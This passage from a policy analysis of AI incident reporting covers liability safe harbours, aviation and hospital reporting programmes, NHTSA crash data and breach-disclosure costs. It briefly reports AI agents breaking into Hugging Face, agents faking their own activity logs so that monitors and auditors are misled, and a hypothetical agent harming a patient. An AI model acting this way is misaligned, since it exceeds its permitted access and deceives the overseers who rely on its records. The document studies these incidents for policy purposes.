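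The immunity in CIRCIA also covers only lawsuits based solely on the act of reporting, such as a customer's claim that A broke a confidentiality agreement by telling the government. The patient's claim would continue because it is about the wrong dose.

CIRCIA gives companies that report on time an advantage over those that don't. If a company ignores the duty to report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass what it receives to prosecutors or regulators. None of the state AI laws offers a similar advantage.

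| Protection | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | Yes | Yes | Officials must protect confidential information | Yes |
| Ban on use in enforcement | No | No | No | Yes, with one exception |
| Reduced penalty | No | No | At the authority's discretion | No fixed reduction |
| Evidentiary privilege | No | No | No | Yes, for the report and drafts made only for it |
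| Immunity from liability | No | No | No | Only from lawsuits over the act of reporting |

Lawmakers could not simply copy these protections into AI law, because CIRCIA mainly protects the victims of attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was the kind of company Congress meant to protect. Shielding a company that someone else has harmed is easier to justify than shielding one whose product did the harm.

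States also have limited power to protect these reports. California can create a privilege for claims under its own law, but federal courts apply federal privilege rules to federal claims, and other states have their own rules. If A's report were protected in California state court but not in a federal court in Texas, A's lawyers would probably write it as if it had no protection. Only Congress could give developers the same protection across the country.

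### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to obtain evidence from a developer. It treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

Suppose the patient was hurt in Lyon by a version of the agent that A had already sold to the clinic. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, A must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take A's trade secrets into account. If A refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A could try to prove otherwise, but would be at a disadvantage.

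The directive has no exception for incident reports, so a report that the AI Office keeps confidential could still reach the patient's lawyer through A, unless national law protects it. If the facts are technically very complex and the patient would find the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

These rules may reduce the disclosure penalty even though they make developers easier to sue, because they apply equally to a rival that reported nothing. That rival cannot keep its evidence from a court just by staying silent. It still has one advantage, because its victims may never learn that an AI system caused their injuries.

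The directive covers fewer incidents than the AI Act. People can claim compensation under it for injuries and for certain damage to property and data, but companies cannot, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It also may not cover a prototype that a developer never released.

### The White House's changing position

In October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). By November the administration's task force was worried that liability would discourage reporting.

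Accounts of the task force's meeting on 12 November differ on whom it wanted to protect. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an official statement about encouraging critical infrastructure providers to come forward without fear of legal consequences. Those providers would usually be the victims of an attack. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) instead describes the task force as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news post and a weaker source than Reuters, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report for the next 12 months.

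A planned presidential memorandum may resolve whether a report can be used against the company that files it. The memorandum would tell agencies to review their policies so that they can limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report security flaws or incidents, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. The source is 정 (2026), *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a South Korean article that relays a Bloomberg story of 7 December. Agencies would have 12 months to act. Companies would still have to repair the damage and prevent it from happening again.

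A memorandum of this kind could protect A from a federal fine, but the patient and California's attorney general could still sue. It covers voluntary reports, so it might not protect A if state law required the report.

The memorandum is meant to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share technical information about threats with the government and each other. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that these protections would expire at the end of that month, and Congress has since extended them only to 11 December. A company deciding whether to share information cannot rely much on protections that might lapse within days.

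### Aviation's protected reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to its database, and returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot.

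FAA rules add two legal protections. The agency may not use an ASRS report in enforcement unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, even if the agency learned of it another way. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, a newsletter comparing ASRS with an AI industry proposal, lists the exclusions as criminal offences, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. The FAA may still record that a pilot broke the rules, and an injured passenger may still sue.

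A pilot writing in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes the kind of mistake the reporting system is good at collecting. The pilot briefly entered controlled airspace without permission because another radio call had blocked the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Radar would have shown the aircraft in the wrong place, but not why the pilot thought it was allowed there.

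ASRS would not have protected A's report about the clinic, because the incident injured somebody. ASRS is designed for near misses, while most reports under the state AI laws will concern actual harm. Developers can therefore cite aviation as a reason to protect reports about near misses, but it is a poor precedent for protecting a report about a death.

ASRS also protects individual pilots more than airlines. Two other programmes are more comparable to an AI developer's situation. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report to a committee that includes the FAA, the airline and usually a union, and employees whose reports the committee accepts generally avoid punishment. Under a separate disclosure programme, an airline can avoid a civil penalty by promptly reporting its own inadvertent violation and fixing the cause.

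Southwest Airlines abused the second programme in 2007. It disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying some of them for days afterwards. The airline later paid a $7.5 million penalty. If an AI safe harbour depended only on filing a report, a developer could likewise report that its test environment was open to the internet and then carry on testing.

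Airline reports also show that an exemption from public-records law gives a company little protection in court. Congress has barred the FAA from releasing information that airlines submit voluntarily under its protected programmes. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky in 2006, the victims' families demanded reports from the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program. A federal court ordered Comair to produce them in 2008, because Congress had restricted what the FAA could release but had not created a privilege that let airlines withhold the reports in lawsuits. In 1997, a Florida court had granted American Airlines a limited privilege for similar reports, so airlines cannot be sure how a judge will rule.

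Even so, ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. Pilots report partly because of the protection, but also because they have a personal interest in avoiding crashes. ASRS warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often an event happens, since reporting is voluntary.

The reports' effect on flight safety is harder to measure. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the government and industry team that worked on reducing it. Over the same period, airlines were also installing better ground-proximity and collision warnings and changing crew training. Safety reports helped experts choose some of these improvements, but nobody can say how much the risk would have fallen without the reports.

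Reports also don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA already had data showing more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

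### Hospitals and the Patient Safety Act

Hospitals have an evidentiary privilege that airlines lack. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally cannot demand that analysis or use it in court. A judge can allow its use in a criminal case, but only after finding that it contains evidence of a crime and that prosecutors cannot reasonably get that evidence elsewhere.

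The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other information the hospital keeps separately. If a nurse gave the wrong dose, the plaintiff can get the chart that shows the dose and question the nurse about it, but the hospital can withhold its later discussion of why two drugs had such similar labels.

In 2019 the inspector general of the federal health department reported that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation. Almost all of these found the work valuable, though some hospitals were uncertain how far the legal protection reached.

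One reason is that the privilege fits badly with mandatory reporting. Florida requires hospitals to keep records of certain adverse incidents, and its constitution gives patients a right to see them. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not withhold these records by sending them to a patient safety organisation. The federal health department had similarly said the year before that records made to satisfy an outside legal requirement do not qualify for the privilege.

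Lawmakers could make the same mistake with AI. If they protected only voluntary reports, requiring reports of more incidents would remove protection from the kinds of reports that developers used to file by choice. CIRCIA avoids this by expressly protecting the reports it requires.

### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, apologising, and offering compensation when its care had been unreasonable. It defended its staff when it believed their care had been appropriate. The programme did not give the health system immunity, and patients who rejected an offer could still sue.

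Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the periods before and after the change, using claims from 1995 to 2007:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

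Claims fell by about 36%, lawsuits by about 65%, and monthly liability costs by about 59%. If the programme caused even half of these declines, being candid saved the hospital money.

The study shows that a large hospital system could admit errors for several years without the overwhelming number of lawsuits that many hospital lawyers had expected. It cannot show that admitting errors reduced malpractice claims, because it had no comparison group and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period.

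A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes is more convincing because it compared them with other hospitals. In *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), Kachalia and colleagues found that trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the hospitals. Most other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. Other hospitals therefore probably can't expect results as good as Michigan's, but the fear that disclosure would bring many more lawsuits looks exaggerated.

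Keeping a doctor's apology out of evidence seems to achieve less than offering the patient compensation. Many states bar plaintiffs from using such apologies in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who do not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued. An apology may alert patients to an error they had not noticed, and these laws do not compensate them for it.

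A developer could copy the Michigan programme without waiting for a new law. If its system harmed a patient, it could tell the clinic and the patient what happened, pay for the treatment and explain what it had changed. This would work less well for an incident that affected thousands of people or led to an investigation, because the developer could not settle with everybody who had an interest in punishing it. An AI developer's admission may also be in the newspapers the same day, whereas a hospital usually discloses an error to one family.

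### The case for a safe harbour

McGregor traces companies' fear of discovery to a basic conflict between incident reporting and liability law. A person who sues for damages has to show harm, which is what an incident database records. The risk is growing because courts are increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

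According to McGregor, many companies track their failures through complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That would help A fix its own test, but a rival with the same fault would learn nothing. The patient's lawyer might also call it a way to hide evidence.

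McGregor has spent eight years asking companies to share incidents, so this account of their motives deserves some weight. But it is one person's explanation, and nobody has measured how many AI incidents companies leave unrecorded because of lawsuits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends changing court discovery rules so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy incident data, but it opposes giving companies blanket immunity merely for obtaining a certificate.

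Several groups have proposed protections, and GovAI's plan to pilot safe harbours makes sense because their benefit is so uncertain. If regulators protected near-miss reports for two years, they could check whether developers filed more of them and whether those reports explained causes or merely repeated public information. GovAI also wants independent investigations, so officials would not have to rely only on the developer's account.

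Besides liability safe harbours, IAPS proposed in 2024 that developers pay a deposit before they join a reporting framework and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith. The deposit would give a developer a reason to keep reporting after its first embarrassing incident.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) recommends a voluntary national reporting hub, modelled partly on ASRS, that would sit between developers and regulators. It would probably be at NIST, the federal standards institute, which does not enforce rules against companies. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, but the staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The proposal calls for steps to minimise retribution but does not specify a legal ban, so a developer's lawyer would probably still advise caution.

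SAFE, the AI industry's own proposal, offers developers even less protection. A company would file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30. But TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that SAFE has no legal safe harbour, no immunity from enforcement and no independent body to hold the data. Companies could not create most of these protections by agreement, because a contract between developers does not bind a prosecutor or an injured third party.

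### Does protection deprive victims of evidence?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that victims need the report as evidence. The patient in the clinic has no access to A's systems and may not even know that an agent changed the schedule. The sentence about the March alert could decide the case, because it shows that A had a warning and ignored it. Companies might also put their most damaging information into protected reports to keep it out of court. California already accuses OpenAI of withholding incident details from its investigators, so its officials are unlikely to welcome a rule that gives companies another ground for withholding information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on liability as a backstop partly because the federal evaluators in its framework could not block the release of a dangerous model.

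Supporters of protection reply that the law can shield the report while still allowing the underlying facts to be used in court. American courts already treat communications with lawyers this way. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company could withhold what its employees told its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A similar rule applies in air crash lawsuits. Plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, which includes its finding of probable cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

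Applied to A, this rule would let the patient's lawyer obtain the March alert, the system logs and the messages engineers sent at the time. The lawyer could also ask the engineer under oath whether they saw an alert in March, and the engineer could not refuse to answer on the grounds that a protected report contained the same fact. But the patient would lose the engineer's later written judgement about what went wrong. This matters because jurors may find a company's own admission more persuasive than an expert's interpretation of its logs.

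The reply works well for a hospital, where law and professional practice require staff to keep medical records. It is weaker for AI because a developer largely decides which logs to keep and for how long. There may also be too many logs to search without a guide. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 test runs to find three incidents, and a plaintiff's lawyer given the same files might find none. OpenAI's agents faked some of their own activity logs, which would mislead anyone who relied on the raw records.

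A fair privilege would therefore also require developers to preserve specified records, as GovAI recommends, and to give injured people a factual chronology that courts could use. The chronology would record that an alert appeared in March and that the test continued. A separate analysis of why the staff continued the test could remain privileged. Lawyers would argue about which document a sentence belonged in, but they already have similar arguments about hospital records and air crashes.

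The objection is much weaker for near misses, since there is no injured person who needs the evidence. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society proposes mandatory reports for deaths and other severe events and voluntary reports for near misses. Lawmakers could follow that division by giving near-miss reports strong protection, as aviation does, and protecting only the analysis in reports about actual harm. They would still need an exception for cases where a developer reports a near miss and then fails to fix the fault, because if the same fault later injures someone, the earlier report is the best evidence that the company knew about it.

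## How the public compares companies that report

If every developer had to publish its incidents, customers would no longer have to guess why a company hadn't published any. They would probably rank companies by the number of incidents reported. That ranking could be wrong even if every company filled in the same form honestly, because a company's incident count depends on how much people use its systems and how many failures it notices, as well as on how safe the systems are.

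### Exposure and detection

Suppose developers A and B use the same form for a year. A's agents work ten times as many hours as B's, and A's monitoring catches 80% of the incidents that occur, while B's catches 20%. If A logs 40 incidents and B logs 10, A looks four times worse, even though each had about 50 incidents and A's rate per hour was a tenth of B's.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
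| Incidents logged | 40 | 10 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 1 million |
| Logged incidents per million hours | 4 | 10 |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents that occurred | 40 / 0.8 = 50 | 10 / 0.2 = 50 |
| True incidents per million hours | 5 | 50 |

Dividing the raw counts by hours reverses the ranking and makes B look 2.5 times worse. Also correcting for detection shows that B is ten times worse. A customer who moved from A to B because of the raw counts would have chosen the more dangerous product, and A would have lost business partly because it looked for problems more carefully.

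A common standard therefore needs a measure of exposure and some check on detection. Exposure should be easier to measure, since developers already track how much their agents run. Detection is harder because nobody has a list of the incidents a company missed. An auditor could estimate A's detection rate by searching A's logs without seeing A's list of known incidents. If the auditor found 30 incidents and A had already recorded 24 of them, A's detection rate would be about 80%. This works only if the auditor and A's monitors don't tend to miss the same incidents. An agent that fakes its activity logs might fool both, which would make A's monitoring look better than it was.

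Incident rates also depend on the kind of work agents do. Suppose every developer's agents cause 100 incidents per million hours of hacking tests and two per million hours of office work. A developer that spends 10% of its agent-hours on hacking tests has an overall rate of 11.8, while one that spends 1% has a rate of about 3. The first developer looks about four times worse because it tests dangerous abilities more, even though both are equally safe at each kind of work.

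*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that usage data either doesn't exist or isn't public for most kinds of AI harm. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that the matching entries covered two cases in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Most of that increase seems to come from a few composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its own users. A company that publishes an estimate of its problem can therefore add far more cases to the count than one that publishes nothing.

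Readers can calculate an incident rate from Anthropic's July review, which found three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, or about two per 100,000. That rate applies only to the tests the review covered.

### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required carmakers and self-driving companies to report crashes on a common form. NHTSA publishes the reports under the companies' names, which makes the order the best available test of how the public compares companies that must all report.

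The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

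| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

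A company must report an alleged crash as soon as it hears of it, before checking whether the allegation is true. If it fails to report, it can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. That maximum is far more than the $1 million per violation that California can impose on an AI developer.

NHTSA publishes the reports on its website each month. Readers can see the company, the vehicle model, the month of the crash, what the vehicle hit and the company's written account. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account.

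Companies do not have to include in their reports how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that hosts the data, warns that a company could report more crashes than another simply because it operates more vehicles over many more miles. It also warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

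Several groups asked NHTSA to fix these problems when it sought approval in 2026 to continue collecting the reports, but it declined. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA argued that reporting mileage would add to companies' work and that it could ask for mileage when it investigated a particular crash. It also rejected independent verification of reports because checking would delay them.

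This is a reasonable answer from an agency looking for defects, because one report of a car driving into a pedestrian can reveal a fault no matter how many miles the rest of the fleet has driven. But NHTSA also publishes the companies' names, and the public will compare the companies whether or not the data is suitable for that.

The 2025 amendment made comparisons over time harder too. It removed the requirement to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated car, so a company's count could have fallen that summer without any improvement in its driving. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, so a reader cannot tell a company with no crashes from one that failed to report them.

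### Rankings by raw count

NHTSA's first figures, released in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* (Stumpf, 2022), an article in *The Drive*, said in its summary that Tesla had more than twice as many crashes as all other carmakers combined. The Associated Press also put Tesla's number in its opening sentence, but followed it immediately with NHTSA's warning against using the figures to compare companies.

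That story, *U.S. safety regulator says automakers reported nearly 400 crashes* (Krisher, 2022), has enough figures to show how much the choice of measure matters. Tesla reported three times as many crashes as Honda, which came second with 90. But Tesla had about 830,000 vehicles with these systems on the road, while Honda said it had about six million. Tesla therefore reported about 33 crashes per 100,000 vehicles, 22 times Honda's rate of 1.5.

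Tesla's cars sent the company crash reports in real time, and most other carmakers had no such system. If Tesla learned of every crash and Honda learned of only one in 20, their actual crash rates per vehicle would be almost the same. Nobody knows the real detection rates. The companies also didn't report how often drivers turned on the driver-assistance systems, so the number of vehicles is a poor measure of exposure.

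Tesla was singled out here even though its rivals had the same duty to report. They were not hiding crashes, but some of them probably had crashes they didn't know about, so the public couldn't see them either. The law had made the comparison depend on which company had the best data instead of which company chose to speak. NHTSA had already used the reports to seek a recall and open investigations, but the articles do not show that Tesla lost sales because it was singled out.

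Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 62 of the 130 crashes, the most of any self-driving company. It also had far more vehicles in use than its rivals. In most of the 130 crashes, another driver hit the automated vehicle from behind.

### What studies of crash rates found

*Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study led by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a very different picture of Waymo. The study reviewed reports of 736 crashes on public roads and estimated that only 22% were serious enough that a driver would normally have to tell the police. Waymo still had the most of these, with 89, compared with 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies combined, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance publication.

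Sixty-four of Waymo's 89 crashes happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 crashes per million miles. In the study, this rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years, which implies about four crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

The result varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where there was little data. A company that operated mostly in San Francisco could look worse than one in Phoenix for reasons unrelated to its software.

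The study could not rank Waymo against Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo's mileage was available. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not the mileage needed to interpret the crash counts. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the company passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Publishing mileage helps a company with many crashes if its crash rate is low, but a company with few crashes and a high rate has good reason to keep its mileage private.

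Journalists sometimes estimate the missing mileage. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes that Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin had reported, and got one crash every 57,000 miles. That is four times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by ordinary drivers (one every 229,000 miles) and almost nine times another benchmark (about one every 500,000 miles).

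Such results depend heavily on which crashes count. In the IIHS study, only 22% of crashes were serious enough to report to the police. At that rate, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles. Three crashes are too few for a reliable ranking. The 22% also comes from other companies, mostly from years when they had to report more minor crashes, so it may be too low for Tesla. The service could well be less safe than a human driver, but the published count cannot show by how much.

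### Same form, different answers

Companies can also fill in the same form differently. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that in reports of crashes involving driverless cars, Waymo entered "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Anyone who selected only the reports marked "None" from 2021 to 2024 would find 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and might conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

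Jang also found a problem with using towing as a sign of a serious crash. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did. This is surprising because the automated vehicle was more often standing still when it was hit. Jang explains that fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if it has little damage. Counting any tow as a sign of severity makes serious crashes while reversing look about ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers. No reversing crashes are classed as serious if only tows of the other vehicle count.

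The companies' written accounts also omit some injuries and airbag deployments. Jang identified 241 crashes in which another part of the form recorded an injury, and in at least 18 of these the written account did not mention it. In at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the account did not mention the airbag. The wording may influence readers too. When Jang used an AI model to classify crashes from the written accounts, the model classified the automated vehicle as having hit the other one in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it had.

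Until May 2026, the public could not read Tesla's accounts of its driverless taxi crashes. In March, Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) to withhold information about eight incidents as confidential business information. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla was the only self-driving operator to withhold every account, and when it released all 17, most described crashes that were not the system's fault. Secrecy may therefore have made Tesla look worse than the accounts would have. But the accounts also showed that remote staff had been driving the car in at least two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

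Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA in June to collect mileage, fleet sizes, road types and the data behind companies' safety claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they accuse Tesla of comparing its own airbag crashes with a broader national category that includes less serious crashes. They also object that Tesla attributes a crash to its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver took back control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla would leave the crash out of its own statistics but, if it was serious enough, would have to report it to NHTSA.

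NHTSA may change its approach. It plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a planned rule on assessing automated driving, under which NHTSA would identify measures for predicting and tracking safety. Collecting mileage is practical, because California's motor vehicle department has done it for years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the department's records to calculate crash rates. News stories were a poor substitute for official reports. In the database of media-reported AI incidents that the paper used for comparison, 57% of months contained no self-driving incident.

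### What data breaches cost companies

The crash reports show how people compare companies but not how much business a company loses as a result. State laws that require companies to tell people about leaks of their personal data provide better evidence of those losses. The first, California's, took effect in 2003, and every US state had one by 2018.

Data breach disclosure laws seem to have helped the public a little. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) used differences in when states adopted the laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. People who learn of a breach can watch their bank accounts, and companies that would have to announce one have more reason to prevent it. The study does not measure what the announcements cost the companies.

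Economists usually estimate that cost with an event study, which compares a company's share price around the announcement with what they would have expected from the rest of the market. The estimates have tended to fall:

- Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach.
- Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a loss of about 0.6% for breaches of personal data.
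- Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) found an average loss of less than 0.3%, apart from a few catastrophic cases.

One explanation is that investors stopped reacting strongly once breach announcements became routine. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found that the market reacted significantly less to breaches after September 2001 than before. But they split their data at a date almost two years before California's law took effect, so the laws cannot be the whole explanation.

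The average loss could also fall because the laws brought smaller breaches to light. Suppose that before a law, companies announce only ten large breaches, each of which costs 5% of market value. The law then adds 90 small ones that cost 0.2% each. The average loss falls from 5% to 0.68%, even though a large breach still costs 5%. Severe breaches can still be expensive. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost about a third of its market value in the week or so after it announced in 2017 that hackers had taken the data of more than 140 million people. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that cyberattacks reduced share prices when the attackers took personal financial information, but had no noticeable effect otherwise.

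No study has established whether the penalty per disclosure shrank because disclosures became routine. Researchers would need to compare breaches of similar severity before and after a disclosure law took effect, including breaches that companies had kept secret. Even then, a fall in the share price would reflect both the harm from the breach and the harm from revealing it, and only the second is a disclosure penalty.

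Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) came closer to separating the two by studying cyberattacks that companies had withheld and others later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when investors learned of a withheld attack, compared with about 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed themselves. Investors may have been punishing concealment. But companies probably hide their worst attacks, so share prices might have fallen more for the withheld attacks even if companies had disclosed them.

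Experience with breach laws suggests, at most, that investors can get used to frequent reports of minor incidents from AI developers. It is no reason to expect that a developer whose agent did serious damage would be forgiven because its rivals had also filed reports.

### Named reports or anonymised summaries

California will send its Legislature anonymised annual summaries of the critical safety incidents that its emergency services office has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

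The best reason to leave out developers' names is that the public would misuse them. California's incident form includes neither agent-hours nor any measure of detection, so readers of a named list would rank A below B in the example at the start of this section. A summary without names can still warn other developers by showing that several have had the same kind of failure.

But totals without an exposure measure can mislead people about the whole industry. If reported incidents rose from four to 12 in a year while the use of agents grew fivefold, incidents per hour of use would have fallen by 40%, but journalists would probably report that incidents had tripled. A very low total could mislead them in the other direction. If no incident in 2026 met California's high threshold, the first summary could be empty, and some readers would take that as evidence that AI agents had behaved well.

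Anonymity is also hard to maintain because only a handful of companies train the largest models. If a summary described agents that broke into a company hosting open-source AI models, anyone who had read the news in July would know whose agents they were. Officials could remove such details, but then other developers would learn less from the incident.

Outsiders can check the data when reports name the company. The IIHS researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because they knew which crashes were Waymo's and could match them with its mileage. Jang could discover that Waymo and Cruise filled in the form differently only because the files named both companies. Naming companies also lets customers reward a safer developer, which gives its rivals a reason to improve.

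The case for naming companies is strongest for serious incidents, because victims and journalists will often identify the developer anyway and a common format would at least let people compare its account with others. Near-miss counts depend mostly on how hard a company looks for them, so naming companies is hardest to justify there. A regulator could name the company when it publishes a serious incident and publish near misses only as totals.

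The regulator should collect agent-hours and evidence about detection from every developer in either case. Developers may object that their usage figures are trade secrets, but the regulator could keep the exact figures confidential and publish ranges, such as "between 1 and 10 million agent-hours". Ranges that wide would not support a precise ranking. In the example, B's 1 million hours and A's 10 million would fall in the same range, so the regulator would have to publish either narrower ranges or the rates.

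## Whether companies look less hard or report less

A reporting duty puts developers on an equal footing only if they obey it. A developer that knows about an incident can hide it illegally. Under most of these laws, a developer can also legally avoid reporting by monitoring its agents so loosely that it never learns of the incident.

### When hiding an incident pays

Suppose a developer has found an incident that it must report. Reporting will cost it *D* in lost customers, lawsuits and official attention. If it says nothing, there is a chance *q* that somebody else exposes the incident. The developer would then lose *C*, which includes any extra anger at the concealment, and pay a fine *F* for not reporting. A developer that cares only about money reports when

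*D* < *q* × (*C* + *F*)

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million, and that hiding it carries a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost $100 million. These figures are invented. Exposure would also bring a fine, set here at $1 million, the most California can charge per violation. Hiding the incident then costs an average of $20.2 million (20% of $101 million), which is less than the cost of reporting, so the developer hides it. The fine accounts for only $200,000 of that average.

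| Change to these figures | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $20.2 million | Hide |
| Fine rises to $150 million | $50 million | $50 million | Neither |
| Chance of exposure rises to 50% | $50 million | $50.5 million | Report |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of reporting | $20 million | $20.2 million | Report, just |
| Fine rises to $600 million | $50 million | $140 million | Report |

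The last row uses the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a quarter of it would make the two costs equal.
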